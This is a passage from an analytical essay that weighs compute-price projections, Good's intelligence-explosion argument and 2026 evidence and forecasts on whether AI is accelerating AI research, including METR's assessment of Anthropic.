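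The second date rests on a calculation of the total supply of computing. In 2005 Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations a second by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars a year would then buy 10³⁵ operations a second, a billion times the capacity of ten billion human brains. *Halfway to the Singularity* objects that he never explains why the decisive multiple is a billion rather than a million or a trillion.

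That choice matters less than the price projection. With a doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 would reach the million-fold version of the threshold in about 2075 and buy 10²⁶ operations a second in about 2092. Neither date is realistic for conventional chips, because their efficiency limit allows a dollar to buy only a few thousand times more computing than it did with the H100.

Kurzweil's other forecasts have also tended to be too early. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites two reviews by volunteers from LessWrong, an online forum. Of 172 predictions he had made for 2009, they judged 42% true and 46% false. Of 105 for 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. Many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction of change but expected it too soon.

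### Does enough hardware produce intelligence?

A fast computer does nothing intelligent without the right program. The Frontier supercomputer reached 10¹⁸ calculations a second in 2022, which matches the speed of fifty human brains by Kurzweil's 2001 estimate and ten thousand by Moravec's, but it did not have human abilities.

A partial reply is that Moravec blamed the slow progress of AI in those decades on the "long stall" in computing power. Since 2010 developers have used far more computing, and their systems have improved greatly. Better algorithms also contributed, but researchers needed chips to find them.

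This reply shows that ability depends on hardware, but not that matching the brain's computation is a threshold. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models, every fivefold increase in computation adds the same amount to a model's ability, with no sudden jump. By Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates, a brain performs between 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations in its first thirty years. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than either estimate, and its developers saw another step in a gradual improvement.

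### From Good's argument to an equation

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for feedback in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion." Good thought the first such machine would probably exist before 2000. Vinge took up the argument in 1993 and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

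Good's argument leaves out how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability doubles the speed of AI research, but that the next doubling takes r times as much work. Each doubling then takes r/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year and r is below 2, an endless series of doublings takes

1/(1 − r/2) years.

With r = 1.5, that is four years. With r = 2, every doubling takes a year, so growth is exponential. With r = 2.5, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, so progress slows.

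For chips, r was only about 1.14, judging by the 18-fold rise in research effort over roughly 21 doublings. Chip progress still did not become self-accelerating, because faster chips did not do the researchers' work. AI systems that can do research would complete that feedback loop.

They would still need to run experiments. In the formula Tadepalli uses, doubling research labor without adding computing for experiments makes research only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Growth then speeds up only if r is below 1.46. The argument depends mainly on whether software progress meets that condition, and nobody has measured r for AI research well enough to know.

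Revenue forms another feedback loop, since better models earn money that pays for more computing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. This happens whenever two quantities grow exponentially at different steady rates and are added together, even without feedback.

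### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

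METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based on Anthropic's capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

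Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. By the formula above, AI would have to make research labor about 2.6 times as productive to do this with computing for experiments held fixed.

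Tadepalli objects that computing would not stay fixed. A company whose researchers get more done has reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from the chips. If labor and experimental computing both rise to 1.9 times their old trend, progress also becomes 1.9 times as fast. Labor alone would have made it only 1.42 times as fast, which is 47% of the extra speed. This agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half. Feedback in software may therefore depend on hardware more than METR's 80% suggests.

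Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's staff found most informative, because it might help competitors, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

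Mowshowitz takes the report as confirmation that AI is close to improving itself, but concedes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much less plausible. The result also surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli uses and who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

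METR also assessed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's staff agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but find it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own work in October 2026. AI was automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved.

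Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement deserved much of the credit for the company's recent advances and faster releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Faridi defines recursive self-improvement as techniques by which AI systems help improve later versions of themselves.

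Both accounts can be true. AI can do a large part of the work without raising the overall pace, if the remaining parts take as long as before or if progress would otherwise have slowed. The definition is also broad enough to cover ordinary help with programming. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from an assessment of this question, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining his company's success to a newspaper and gave no measured speed-up.

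Even METR's doubled pace would not show that AI has entered the kind of growth that leads to a finite date. A one-time doubling makes a straight line steeper, but a runaway requires the speed-up to keep growing, and there are hardly any data on that. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a speed-up due to AI of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. These two uncertain figures are compatible with either exponential or linear growth in the extra speed, which rises from 0.2 to 0.7. If it keeps multiplying 3.5-fold every six months, progress in November 2027 will be nearly ten times as fast as it was historically. If it instead keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, progress will be 2.7 times as fast.

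### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

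They used several methods, most of which pointed to 2027:

- Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives a date by the end of 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending what employees say about how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, adjusted to match a speed-up of 1.7, gives February 2027.

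This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates will be too early.

The group's forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, partly because the group now thought the length of programming tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. In August, under even their most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November was less than 4%. Forecasters should change their minds when surprised, but a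 surprise this large is also a reason to distrust the precision of the new dates.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests).

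| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion, with AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | median 2040 |
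| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2047 |
| AI experts | April–May 2026 | Same | median 2050 |

The last two medians assume that the event happens this century. The panel also answered before METR's report, and the panel's milestone requires success in every such occupation, including those where AI is weakest. These differences explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but not the disagreement between Erdil and the AI Futures Project, since both gave their forecasts in the same month.

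### How much these dates depend on chips

Moravec and Kurzweil derived their dates from the price of computing, so if the doubling time of computing per dollar changes, their dates change too. The dates from Erdil and the panel are judgments based on many kinds of evidence and have no fixed relation to chip prices.

The AI Futures Project falls in between. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the group's model, which sets the level of "effective compute" an AI needs before it can replace programmers. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In August the group began to estimate that level from how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the forecasters expect that extra 0.5 to keep doubling.

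By a rough calculation, cheaper chips matter little to such a forecast in the short run. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. Cheaper chips contribute a factor of 1.49 to that growth. If chips stopped getting cheaper while spending grew as before, effective compute would still grow twentyfold a year, and a milestone expected in twelve months would arrive less than two months late. The loss would matter much more over ten years, because spending cannot keep growing so fast and cheaper chips would have to supply more of the growth.

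### Would the change show in the economy?

Stanisław Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Such a change should be visible in productivity, the value an economy produces per hour of work. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that American productivity rose by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019, even though computing improved by many orders of magnitude in the later period.

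Those figures end before today's AI systems, so they are evidence about cheap computing, not about machines that can do research. The same essay cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI could raise productivity growth to as much as 3.5 to 4% a year. At that rate, the economy would double in about twenty years, which would be a remarkable boom but still ordinary exponential growth.

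### A right date for the wrong reason

Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI may turn out to be right, or even slightly late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is correct. But the price curve he published in 2001 overestimated how much computing $1,000 would buy in 2025 by a factor of almost 300. The $1,000 budget had little to do with when a company could build such a machine, because a company could buy the predicted amount of computing for $300,000, and AI developers spend billions.

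Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 for the singularity could also prove right despite flaws in his argument. He had described a leveling off of clock speeds as a sign that no singularity was coming. Clock speeds did level off in the early 2000s, but AI kept improving on chips that did more work in parallel.

A correct date is weak evidence for the reasoning behind it, because several kinds of reasoning can lead to the same year. If a sound method would pick the right five-year period half the time and a poor one a tenth of the time, a success raises the odds that the method was sound only fivefold. Interim predictions can test a method much sooner. By that standard, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would vindicate the AI Futures Project's November forecast but not its August model, which had treated the pace that METR reported in November as very unlikely.
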